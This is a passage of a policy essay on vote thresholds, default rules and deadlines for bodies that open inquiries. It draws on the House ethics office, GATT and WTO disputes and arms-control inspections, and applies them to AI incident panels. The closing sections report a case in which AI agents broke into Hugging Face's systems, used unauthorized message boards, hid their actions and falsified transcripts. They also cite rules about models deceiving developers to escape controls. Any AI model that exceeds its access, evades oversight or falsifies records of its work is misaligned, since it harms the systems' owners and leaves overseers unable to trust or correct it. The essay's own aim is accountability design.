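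The office cannot subpoena evidence or punish anyone, and its reports may not state whether the person is guilty. The ethics committee makes those decisions. Vermeule recommends a similar division of labor, in which a small group starts the process and a larger one is responsible for the outcome. Here, though, the small group must include someone from each side.

### What the office has opened

The board authorized its first investigation on February 23, 2009, according to Barnes (2023), a board member who testified to Congress about its work. By mid-2010 it had reported opening 69 investigations. It had referred 21 of them to the committee by that autumn and opened none in the third quarter, according to Roll Call's *Ethics Office Started No New Probes in Third Quarter* (2010). In the next Congress, it had reviewed 32 matters by the end of June 2012, sending ten to the committee for further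 review and recommending that the committee dismiss eight, according to Roll Call's *Ethics Office Began Nine Probes in Second Quarter* (2012).

According to the Office of Congressional Conduct's *First Quarter 2026 Report* (2026), the board opened 18 preliminary reviews in the current Congress from January 2025 through March 2026. It ended six and moved 12 to the second phase. By the end of March it had sent eight of those 12 to the committee: four with a recommendation for further review, three with a recommendation to dismiss and one unresolved. The last was unresolved because the committee had asked the office to stop work and hand the matter over, not because the board had tied.

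The committee took action after several of these referrals. The office sent the committee its report on Mike Collins in October 2025, about a year before the committee's findings against him. The board voted on March 4, 2026, to refer a matter about Tony Gonzales, eight days before the committee announced its formal inquiry. The formal charges against Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick included allegations that the office had referred. The committee can open cases without a referral, so it might have taken up all three anyway. Still, the cases show that reviews started by as few as two people can withstand scrutiny by a larger, evenly split body.

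The office was nevertheless idle for the first months of 2025. The House had renamed it and renewed its authority for the new Congress, according to *House Office of Congressional Conduct*, a later edition of Straus's report (2024). But House leaders had not appointed a board more than three months into the session, Roll Call's *‘Nothing but a pattern’: Ethics advocates alarmed by delay for House watchdog* (2025) reported in April. Without a board, the office could not start inquiries or hire staff. Raw Story's *Mike Johnson stymied investigations into House members by gutting watchdog*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that about 4,000 complaints were left waiting and that the delay was the longest in the office's history.

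Speaker Mike Johnson named a board for the Office of Congressional Conduct on May 13. It had no alternates, but its four members, two chosen by each leader, were enough for a quorum, according to Roll Call's *After delay, Johnson appoints ethics watchdog board members* (2025). Johnson declined to explain the delay in naming the board, which gained its fifth and sixth members in June.

Eight days after the appointments, the board opened seven reviews at once. These were more than half of the 13 it opened in 2025, according to the Office of Congressional Conduct's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Report* (2026). From the board's appointment to the end of March 2026, it opened about 1.7 reviews a month, close to the 1.8 a month in 2011 and the first half of 2012. The recent rate may overstate the board's usual pace, because the first seven reviews probably included complaints that had piled up. Still, the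 comparison suggests that the lack of a board accounts for much of the low total.

A low threshold reduces the harm from a few empty seats, but it cannot help when there is nobody to vote, as the Federal Election Commission has also found. With two members on each side, a four-vote rule would have required all of them to agree, while the office needed only one vote from each side. A charter could prevent a completely empty board by keeping members in their seats until their successors arrive. An appointing official could then still change the membership, but could not shut the panel down by failing to appoint anyone.

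### Five thresholds compared

The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Suppose a panel has three members from the side of the person or company under suspicion and three from a rival side. Some complaints are sound, meaning that an inquiry would confirm them, and others are unfounded, but the members can't be sure which are which before an inquiry.

Each member votes independently. If a complaint is sound, each rival votes to open an inquiry with probability 0.9 and each member on the target's side with probability 0.2. If it is unfounded, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02. Rivals are suspicious but more likely to support a sound complaint than an unfounded one, and the target's side is protective but occasionally willing to support an inquiry.

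A sound complaint has about a 38% chance of opening an inquiry on a panel that needs four of six votes. All three rivals vote yes with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and at least one member of the target's side joins them with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. The product is 0.356. Yes votes from exactly two rivals and at least two members of the target's side add 0.025. The remaining combination, one rival and all three members of the target's side, is very unlikely.

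The same method gives the other rates. The third rule adds a seventh, neutral member, who votes to open with probability 0.7 if the complaint is sound and 0.1 if it is unfounded. The last two columns assume that the three members of each side vote as a bloc, so the probabilities apply to the whole side.

| Rule for opening | Sound, independent votes | Unfounded, independent votes | Sound, bloc votes | Unfounded, bloc votes |
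|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | 38% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| One from each side | 49% | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| Four of seven, with a neutral member | 71% | 2% | 70% | 6% |
| Three of six | 85% | 15% | 92% | 51% |
| Any two | 99% | 52% | 92% | 51% |

When members vote independently, the four-of-six rule misses most sound complaints. The House office's rule, which requires one vote from each side, does somewhat better. A three-vote rule catches most sound complaints, because the rivals can usually supply all three votes themselves.

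If each side votes as a bloc, several of these rules become equivalent. Requiring four of six votes has the same effect as requiring one vote from each side, since both blocs must agree. Requiring any two votes has the same effect as requiring three, because either bloc can open an inquiry alone. A designer who expects strict discipline on both sides therefore only has to decide whether one side can open an inquiry without the other.

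The percentages also don't show how many inquiries the panel would run. Suppose 100 complaints arrive and 20 are sound. With independent votes, a panel using the four-of-seven rule opens inquiries into about 14 of the sound complaints and two of the unfounded ones. Under the three-of-six rule, it opens inquiries into about 17 sound complaints and 12 unfounded ones. That is about three more sound cases and ten more needless inquiries, so the three-of-six rule is better only if missing a sound case is at least three and a half times as bad as running a needless inquiry. With bloc votes, missing a sound case would have to be about eight times as bad.

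The lower threshold may still be better. Eight needless inquiries could be worth opening to avoid missing an AI incident that later recurs with worse consequences, but probably not if the complaints are about minor expense claims.

The neutral member looks like the best choice under both assumptions about voting, but the results depend heavily on whether that person is really neutral. A seventh member who voted like the target's side would cut the rate for sound complaints from 71% to 48%. One who voted like the rivals would raise it to 80%, but would also raise the rate for unfounded complaints from 2% to 8%.

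Vacancies change the ranking too. If each side has only two members and the panel still needs four votes, the chance of opening an inquiry into a sound complaint falls to about 3%, compared with 36% under the one-from-each-side rule.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the possibility that members may vote differently when the threshold changes. On a panel that needs four votes, a rival can embarrass the other side by voting to pursue a weak complaint, knowing that the motion will almost certainly fail. Once three votes are enough, the same vote starts an inquiry that needs staff and may end in a public dismissal, so rivals might become more careful. They might also become more aggressive, because they can now get what they want.

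Changes in how rivals vote could have a very large effect. In the example with independent votes, the panel opens inquiries into 15% of unfounded complaints under the three-of-six rule. That share would fall to about 1% if each rival's chance of supporting an unfounded complaint fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and rise to 53% if that chance rose to 0.8. The example does not show how rivals' voting would change, so it cannot be used to judge whether the rule is prudent or reckless.

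Members on the target's side may also behave differently when their votes no longer decide the outcome. Some might feel free to support an inquiry that will happen anyway and gain credit for fairness, while others might stop reading the file. Because members remember earlier cases, each side might hold back from investigating the other in the hope of similar treatment, as many observers believe happened in the House after 1997, or one hostile inquiry might provoke another. The example leaves out both of these possibilities because it treats every complaint as separate.

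It also assumes a constant supply of complaints. People who see a panel open most sound cases may bring it more of them, including cases they would once have considered hopeless. Opponents looking for publicity may also bring more unfounded ones. Dividing cases into sound and unfounded is also crude for incidents, where an inquiry may find no misconduct and still explain why a system failed. Such an inquiry is worth opening, although a panel looking only for guilt would count it as a mistake.

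The example is therefore most useful for checking a proposed rule. A designer can replace the invented probabilities with a range of plausible ones and discard any rule that fails for most of them.

### Harassment and overload

Many people object that rivals with the power to open inquiries will use it to harass the other side and will overload the panel with weak cases. This could happen in principle, and the example shows how large the problem could be, since disciplined rivals open inquiries into half of all unfounded complaints.

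The House office provides some evidence on overload. In the first quarter of 2014, private citizens contacted it about 110 times and it began 17 preliminary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Ethics Office* (2014). In the first quarter of 2026, it received 3,357 communications, about 30 times as many, and began five. Reviews did not increase with communications because each review still needed the support of two board members. Sorting the messages takes staff time, but a higher voting threshold would not reduce that work, which comes from inviting the public to write in.

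The record on harassment is more mixed. Of the 18 reviews opened from January 2025 through March 2026, the board ended six early and recommended dismissing three more. So in half of the reviews, someone went through at least a preliminary inquiry that did not lead to a recommendation to continue. Some of those cases may have been worth checking, and stopping a review does not prove that the complaint was malicious. Earlier results varied widely. The board ended 11 reviews in the first quarter of 2014 but only two in the second quarter of 2019, when it moved seven to the second phase, according to Roll Call's *Office of Congressional Ethics has undertaken 9 investigations since April* (2019).

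A short first stage limits the damage a review can do. The board opened seven reviews on May 21, 2025, and by June 17, less than four weeks later, it had ended three and moved the other four forward. The office notifies the person concerned and the ethics committee when it opens a review, and its quarterly statistics do not name people at that stage. People under review also have a right to a lawyer, and the board may not hold using one against them. These protections would be worth copying whatever the number of votes required, though a leak could still reveal who is under review.

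The office has referred members of both parties to the House Committee on Ethics. In July 2025 the committee published its findings on two of these referrals, one about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, and the other about Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican. The committee reports that it received a referral about Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, in June 2026. One would expect referrals from both parties under a rule that requires a signature from each side, so they offer little reassurance about a rule that lets one side act alone. The office has never tried such a rule for opening a case. Three members from one side can move a review into its second phase, but the published counts do not show how the votes split, so outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

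A better-supported complaint about the House arrangement is that it duplicates work. When the office refers a case, the ethics committee starts its own investigation, so the same person may have to answer the same questions twice. Michael Guest, the committee's chair, cited this duplication in April 2026 when he proposed bringing the office under his committee, according to Grayer (2026), in *Ethics reforms won’t come easy on Capitol Hill after misconduct scandals*. He also wanted more investigators and said simpler procedures would speed up cases.

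A merger could save time, but it would put the easier route to an inquiry under the control of the body it was meant to bypass. Even if the two-signature rule were kept, an evenly split committee might control the staff and budget needed to carry out the inquiries. The House can already avoid duplication without a merger, because the committee can ask the office to hand over a single matter. When the committee did so in November 2025, the board agreed but decided to ask for monthly updates on the committee's investigation. That is a sensible precaution, since a committee can also take over a case to keep it from being investigated.

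A panel that wants to let one side open inquiries alone, but fears abuse, could limit how often each side does so. Each side might be allowed to open two inquiries a year with three votes, and every further inquiry would need four. This would cap the number of hostile inquiries and give members a reason to save their openings for the strongest complaints. The limit would have to rise with the caseload. Otherwise, if a company had three serious incidents in a year, its own appointees could block the third inquiry.

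## Deciding what happens when the panel ties or does not act

Under a quota like that, the company's appointees could block the third inquiry because the rules treat a failed vote as a refusal. A charter can set the opposite default, so that an inquiry opens unless enough members vote to stop it.

If everyone votes, a rule that opens an inquiry unless enough members vote to stop it has the same effect as a lower opening threshold. On a six-seat panel where stopping an inquiry takes four votes, any three members can get one opened by not voting to stop it. The two kinds of rule can give different results when members abstain or are absent, or when seats are vacant.

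| Situation on a six-seat panel | Four votes needed to start | Four votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Four for, two against | Inquiry | Inquiry |
| Three for, three against | No inquiry | Inquiry |
| Two for, three against, one absent | No inquiry | Inquiry |
| Two for, four against | No inquiry | No inquiry |
| Three seats vacant | No inquiry, whatever the members want | Inquiry, whatever the members want |

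The invented probabilities used earlier to compare thresholds show the size of the effect. When all six members vote independently, a sound complaint has a 38% chance of opening an inquiry if four votes are needed to start it, and 85% if four votes are needed to stop it. If one of the three rivals is away, the chance falls to 9% under the first rule and rises to 90% under the second. For an unfounded complaint, the absence lowers the chance from 1% to almost zero under the first rule and raises it from 15% to 28% under the second.

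A depleted panel with a stopping rule will therefore open too many inquiries, perhaps more than its staff can handle. But the panel can close needless inquiries once its vacancies are filled, whereas evidence may disappear if an inquiry has to wait through a long vacancy. The two parties in the US House thought the default important enough to shut down the ethics committee over it in 2005.

### Trade disputes before and after the default changed

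From 1948 to 1995, a government could complain under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that another had broken the trade rules, and a panel, usually of three independent experts, could then examine the complaint. But the member governments, including the accused, made decisions by consensus. According to *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement*, a chief criticism of the system was that the accused government could delay or block a case at several stages on its own.

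Nobody can reliably count the panels that governments blocked this way. *GATT disputes*, a history by World Trade Organization staff, identifies 316 disputes and 157 panels or working groups. Many disputes ended in a settlement or a withdrawal, so the lack of a panel does not by itself show that anyone blocked one. In the early years, governments also did not always put their requests for talks in writing.

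GATT members reversed the default for opening a case before they created the WTO. Their decision of April 12, 1989, applied on a trial basis to complaints brought from May 1 (GATT, 1989). If the complaining government asked for a panel, the GATT Council had to set one up no later than its second meeting on the request, "unless at that meeting the Council decides otherwise." The Council would still adopt panel reports by consensus, so the losing government could block the result. In *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Ruling on Section 337 Proceedings*, a dispatch from Geneva dated the day of the decision, Raghavan (1989) reported that the United States had just blocked a report against its patent procedures for the third time.

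Governments adopted 85 of the 109 panel reports issued before 1990, or 78%, but only 11 of the 27 issued from 1990 to 1995, or 41%. One explanation is that governments blocked more reports because they could no longer block cases from opening. Another is that more of the later disputes arose under separate agreements on subsidies and unfairly low pricing, where adoption rates were lower anyway. These figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Even when a government blocked adoption, a panel had already examined the complaint and written a report, which does not happen when a government blocks the opening of a case.

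The WTO replaced GATT in 1995 and reversed both defaults. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a complainant gets a panel by the second meeting unless all members agree not to set one up. The complainant is a member, so the others cannot stop the panel without its consent.

An accused government could still stall an approved case by refusing to talk, disputing its scope or rejecting every proposed panelist, so the WTO rules supply a default for each:

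- If the accused government does not answer a request for talks within ten days, the complainant can go straight to asking for a panel.
- If the parties do not agree on other terms within 20 days, the panel works under standard terms of reference that cover the matter as the complainant described it.
- If they have not agreed on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them.

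Many regional trade agreements have no reliable way to appoint panelists when the parties deadlock over them, and *Barriers to Panel Composition* warns that one party can still use this gap to block a case indefinitely. An incident panel has the same weakness if a company must agree to the choice of investigators.

WITA's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026), a presentation from a Washington trade association, counts 631 requests for talks, 376 panels and 297 panel reports at the WTO from 1995 through 2024. That is about 21 requests a year, compared with fewer than seven disputes a year under GATT. The WTO has more members and covers more kinds of trade, so the default can explain only part of the increase. The share of disputes that reached a panel rose less, from about 50% under GATT to 60% under the WTO.

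Blocking has since returned at a later stage. The United States used the consensus rule for appointments to keep the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body empty, so the body can no longer hear appeals from panel reports. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal and leave the case unresolved. CSDS (2026), a research center in Brussels, calls the result a paralysis. Yet governments still bring cases, and complaints in 2025 were at their highest since 2019, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). They may want a panel's findings for use in negotiations even when the report is not final.

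The WTO's rule only partly suits an incident panel. A government that complains to the WTO has a trade interest at stake and argues its own case, which discourages frivolous complaints. Writing to an incident panel takes a member of the public almost no effort, and the panel's staff do the work. It would be reckless to let every such message open a full inquiry unless the whole panel objected. The right to open an inquiry this way makes more sense for a small group who must answer for using it, such as panel members or a chief investigator.

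### A right to inspect that states leave unused

Arms control has rules of both kinds. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives each member state the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another. The state sends its request to the Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, and at the same time to the Director-General of the organization that carries out inspections. The Director-General checks that the request meets the formal requirements and starts preparing. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival.

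The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. The Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, rounded up, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote against it. The requesting state and the inspected state may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, their recusals make the inspection harder to stop rather than harder to start, because 31 votes are still needed but only 39 members can vote. The inspection then goes ahead if nine of those members don't vote against it.

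The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses the opposite default. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council, so 22 members can prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

| System | Decision that needs votes | Fewest members who can prevent an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| GATT before May 1989 | Consensus to open | 1 |
| WTO | Consensus not to open | All of them, including the complainant |
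| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop | 31 |
| Nuclear test ban inspection | 30 of 51 to start | 22 |

The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so its rule has never been used. The chemical weapons rule has been law since 1997, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, though governments have had reason to. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one of the targets.

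The threat of an inspection may deter violations, which would partly explain the disuse. States may also be put off by the risks of requesting one. The requesting state must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish or malicious, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The Council also reviews afterward whether the state abused its right and, if so, whether it should help pay for the inspection. The requesting state takes these risks alone, though all members benefit if a violator is caught. By contrast, a government that wins a trade case may regain a market for its own exporters.

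States also have less confrontational options. The International Peace Institute (2017) reports that investigations of alleged chemical weapons use can begin at a state's request or on the initiative of the inspection organization's head, with a team deployed in under 24 hours. An incident panel might similarly let its chief investigator open inquiries on their own initiative. Members who work in the industry may hesitate to accuse a company that could later employ them or buy from them, whereas opening inquiries is part of an investigator's job.

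### Events that start an inquiry without a vote

Mandatory triggers remove the choice of whether to investigate. The best-known example is Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, which requires the country where an aircraft accident happens to open an investigation. United States law gives this duty to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can decide how detailed each investigation should be but not whether to open one. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), Annex 13 also requires investigations of near misses, without assigning blame.

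A crash makes a good trigger because people outside the airline can see it and will usually agree that it happened. AI incidents are harder to recognize. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. The criteria work as a series of gates:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does some exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm.
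4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach one of the two highest levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Did it do irreversible damage with effects across borders?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, most of them documented cases. Five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. The method involved judgment, so other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. Ten cases are also too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail.

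The three discarded cases show why an incident panel should not simply copy these gates. One was an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another involved military targeting, which was out of scope under existing legal exclusions. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of the attack.

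That may be right for an international alarm, but a panel that examines company conduct would want to know why the company did not pass on the warning. The ricin case raises a related difficulty, which is that an inquiry might have to find out whether AI contributed. Requiring proof of this before opening an inquiry can rule out the cases that most need investigation. A credible sign that an AI system was involved would be a better test.

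Laws passed so far use triggers mainly to make companies report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these laws. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

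A panel could treat such a report as its own trigger, but that trigger would have the same gaps as these definitions. The European definition mostly requires actual harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, which the developer may be unable to see. California does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, even before harm occurs, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

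The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, prefers narrow triggers for reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report differently from one another. The Forum wants concrete thresholds, set with input from the companies that must report, and would generally keep the sharing of near misses voluntary.

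Its point about volume is fair, and companies know things about their systems that a drafter needs. But those companies would be the subjects of any inquiry, and a high threshold protects them in every future case without anyone having to cast a vote. If reporting near misses stays voluntary, a company can also keep the panel from learning about a failure that was harmless only by luck. A compromise would be to require brief reports of near misses but make inquiries mandatory only for the most dangerous kinds, such as a loss of control.

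### How a company could avoid a trigger

With a trigger, people argue about whether the triggering event happened instead of whether to investigate. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually hold the evidence about the early stages of an incident and have the least incentive to report it. If the developer also rates the incident's severity, it can keep the case from the panel by choosing a lower rating.

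Two of the ten test incidents involved sexualized deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Both reached the third severity level in several categories, but neither reached the fourth in any. The researchers were able to escalate them only by assessing many small harms together. A company that assessed each image or conversation separately could follow the scale honestly and still never report anything severe.

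Splitting an incident has the same effect. One of California's thresholds is death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. Suppose the same fault in a medical system seriously injures 20 people on each of three occasions. The 60 injuries pass the threshold only if they are counted as one incident. European rules already require financial companies to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. An AI panel could do the same, though someone would have to investigate enough to know that the cause is the same.

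A company may also avoid an inquiry by reporting late. If the deadline runs from the day the company concludes that an incident qualifies, it can put off that conclusion. Meanwhile it may overwrite logs, change the model or lose the employees who remember what happened. A company can also have honest reasons for delay. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports. A panel can address this concern by asking for a brief notice soon after anyone at the company first suspects a qualifying event, and for the analysis later.

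Several other rules would make evasion harder. Panel staff, rather than the company, could assign the severity level, using the highest plausible level until evidence supports a lower one. An unexplained late report could itself trigger an inquiry. Users, employees and outside researchers could also report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A panel that relied only on a company's automated alerts would miss many such incidents.

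These rules would also cause more false alarms. It helps if a trigger starts only a short preliminary inquiry, with enough power to secure the logs and interview a few people, and the panel votes later on whether to stop. Even then, a simple harm trigger works poorly for some harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These cases are ongoing, with no single starting date, so they would set off the trigger permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal rise above a baseline, but companies that set their own baselines could set them high.

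### What should follow a refusal

Drafters cannot foresee every event that deserves an inquiry, so some cases will still need a vote. The first safeguard for those cases is a deadline, because without one a panel can refuse a case by never voting on it. Twelve hours is enough for the chemical weapons council because it decides only whether a request is plainly improper. Members who must judge technical evidence need longer, perhaps 30 days. If the inquiry opens automatically at the deadline, members who favor it may stall, so any member should be able to call a vote earlier. The company should also have to preserve its records from the day the request arrives until nobody can challenge a refusal. This can mean keeping users' private conversations for months, which is a reason to limit which records the company must keep and who can read them.

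Members who vote no should have to publish their reasons. This exposes weak excuses and lets readers compare how the same members treat similar cases. But it may not change the result. The 1989 trade decision required governments that objected to a panel report to give written reasons at least ten days before the meeting, and governments still blocked most of the reports issued over the next few years. Members can also learn to write reasons that sound respectable and reveal little. At the Federal Election Commission, a brief mention of prosecutorial discretion became enough to keep the courts from reviewing a tied vote.

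A short list of permitted grounds for rejecting a request would make published reasons more useful. The chemical weapons council may reject a request as frivolous, abusive or out of scope, but not because an inspection would be expensive or awkward. An incident panel could add another ground, that another body is already investigating the same facts. Members voting no would then have to choose a ground and cite the part of the file that supports it.

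Publishing the preliminary file would let outsiders check the refusal, but it could also identify a whistleblower, reveal a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, or spread an accusation against an engineer who never had a chance to answer it. A correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the accusation. Colleagues may be able to work out who complained even from a carefully edited version.

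For most refusals, the panel could publish a summary of the event, the vote and the reasons without naming individuals, and give the complete file to an outside reviewer. It could release more once the company has fixed the flaw and the people concerned have responded. An incident panel can do this more easily than an ethics committee because it can open an inquiry into an event without accusing anyone in particular. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing to investigate than for refusing to publish. A state under a chemical weapons inspection, for example, may shield sensitive equipment and unrelated secrets, but it must give inspectors enough access to establish the relevant facts.

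The outside reviewer could also hear appeals. A complainant who believes the panel ignored evidence would ask the reviewer to send the case back or order an inquiry. The reviewer should decide afresh whether the complaint meets the standard for opening one. It would have the same thin file as the panel, so an appeal would accomplish little if the reviewer deferred to the members who voted no. Companies will want the same right when a panel opens an inquiry. That is fair, but the investigation should continue during the appeal. Otherwise a company could use the appeal to delay the collection of evidence, and the WTO's empty Appellate Body shows how long an appeal can last.

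A separate body that can open the case itself offers stronger protection, because it can still act when the first panel has lost its members. Chemical weapons law has a mild version of this for states that want an explanation rather than an inspection. A state can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to reply. If the requesting state finds the reply unsatisfactory, it can request a group of experts and then a special session of the Council. If it still has doubts after 60 days, it can take the matter to a special session of the conference of all member states.

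The main objections to a second body are cost and repetition. Complainants may take every refusal to it, and a company or employee cleared by one set of investigators may face another. The two bodies could also reach different conclusions about the same incident. A charter can limit these problems by letting the second body act only after a refusal, a missed deadline or the loss of a quorum, and by requiring it to start from the first panel's file. The second body also needs its own budget and members whom the company did not appoint, or the people who blocked the case may be able to block it again.

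## Investigations that AI companies arrange themselves

A second body can take over a refused case only if a first panel exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No standing panel had the job of deciding whether outsiders should investigate. OpenAI made that decision itself and brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

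An AI company that arranges its own investigation decides whether to open the inquiry. Outside investigators also need the company's agreement on which questions they can ask, which dates they can examine and which records they can see. By refusing any of these, the company can keep them away from a matter without a vote.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 16 days after the end of the period they were to study, and started at its offices that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their report on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI's own.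 They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was reasonable, because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but it also invited an explanation that had little to do with how OpenAI trains or supervises its agents.

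The investigators could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the report about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

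OpenAI also set the date range, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. In a conference presentation, the company had said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training as early as May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The investigators could not investigate either claim.

Their view of the incident changed a great deal between visits, mainly because OpenAI gave them more transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned.

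| Dates on site | Transcripts available | How complete the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set came from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board, a method close to one the investigators had proposed. Most of the published analysis depends on this larger set. The investigators learned only during the August 15–16 visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and they eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, they would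 have missed the falsification and relied on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, since nothing obliged it to. The weakness is that they could not decide on their own to take more time.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI helpers to read them. These helpers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind the other 5% of the agents. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the helpers had deliberately misled them.

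### Who could change the report

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the drafts in response to OpenAI's comments.

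The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe it. They wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A future panel could include a similar statement, which helps readers judge whether to worry about the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

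It cannot show what investigators left out or softened themselves. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote shows that a company can influence a report without editing it, because investigators need to be invited to the next inquiry.

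The terms of these investigations vary by project. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Companies can evidently accept less control over what outsiders publish, but the terms are negotiated again for each project.

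### Why a better voting rule would not be enough

Suppose five independent experts had formed an incident panel in July 2026, with three votes needed to open an inquiry, and had voted 5–0 to investigate how training produced the agents' behavior. They would have needed access to the training data, the model and the people who trained it. If OpenAI had refused that access, the panel could not have carried out the inquiry.

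The usual formula puts the blocking group on that panel at three members. In practice, OpenAI could block the inquiry without holding a seat, much as an accused government could block a trade case before 1989. It could still do so if the threshold were lowered to one vote.

A voting rule matters only once the company has a duty to cooperate. The trade rules adopted in 1994 supply standard terms when the parties cannot agree, and a contract with an AI company could set out the duty to cooperate in the same way. If the two sides did not agree on the scope of an inquiry within a week, it would cover the incident as the panel described it, and the company would have to hand over a standard set of records by a fixed date. The panel would also need a way to enforce the contract, such as a clause allowing it to go to court or an arbitrator.

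Outsiders can learn some things about an incident without being invited to investigate. Hugging Face analyzed its own records of the attack and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. But a victim's records cannot show how the agents reasoned or what happened in training, and many AI incidents have no victim with a security team.

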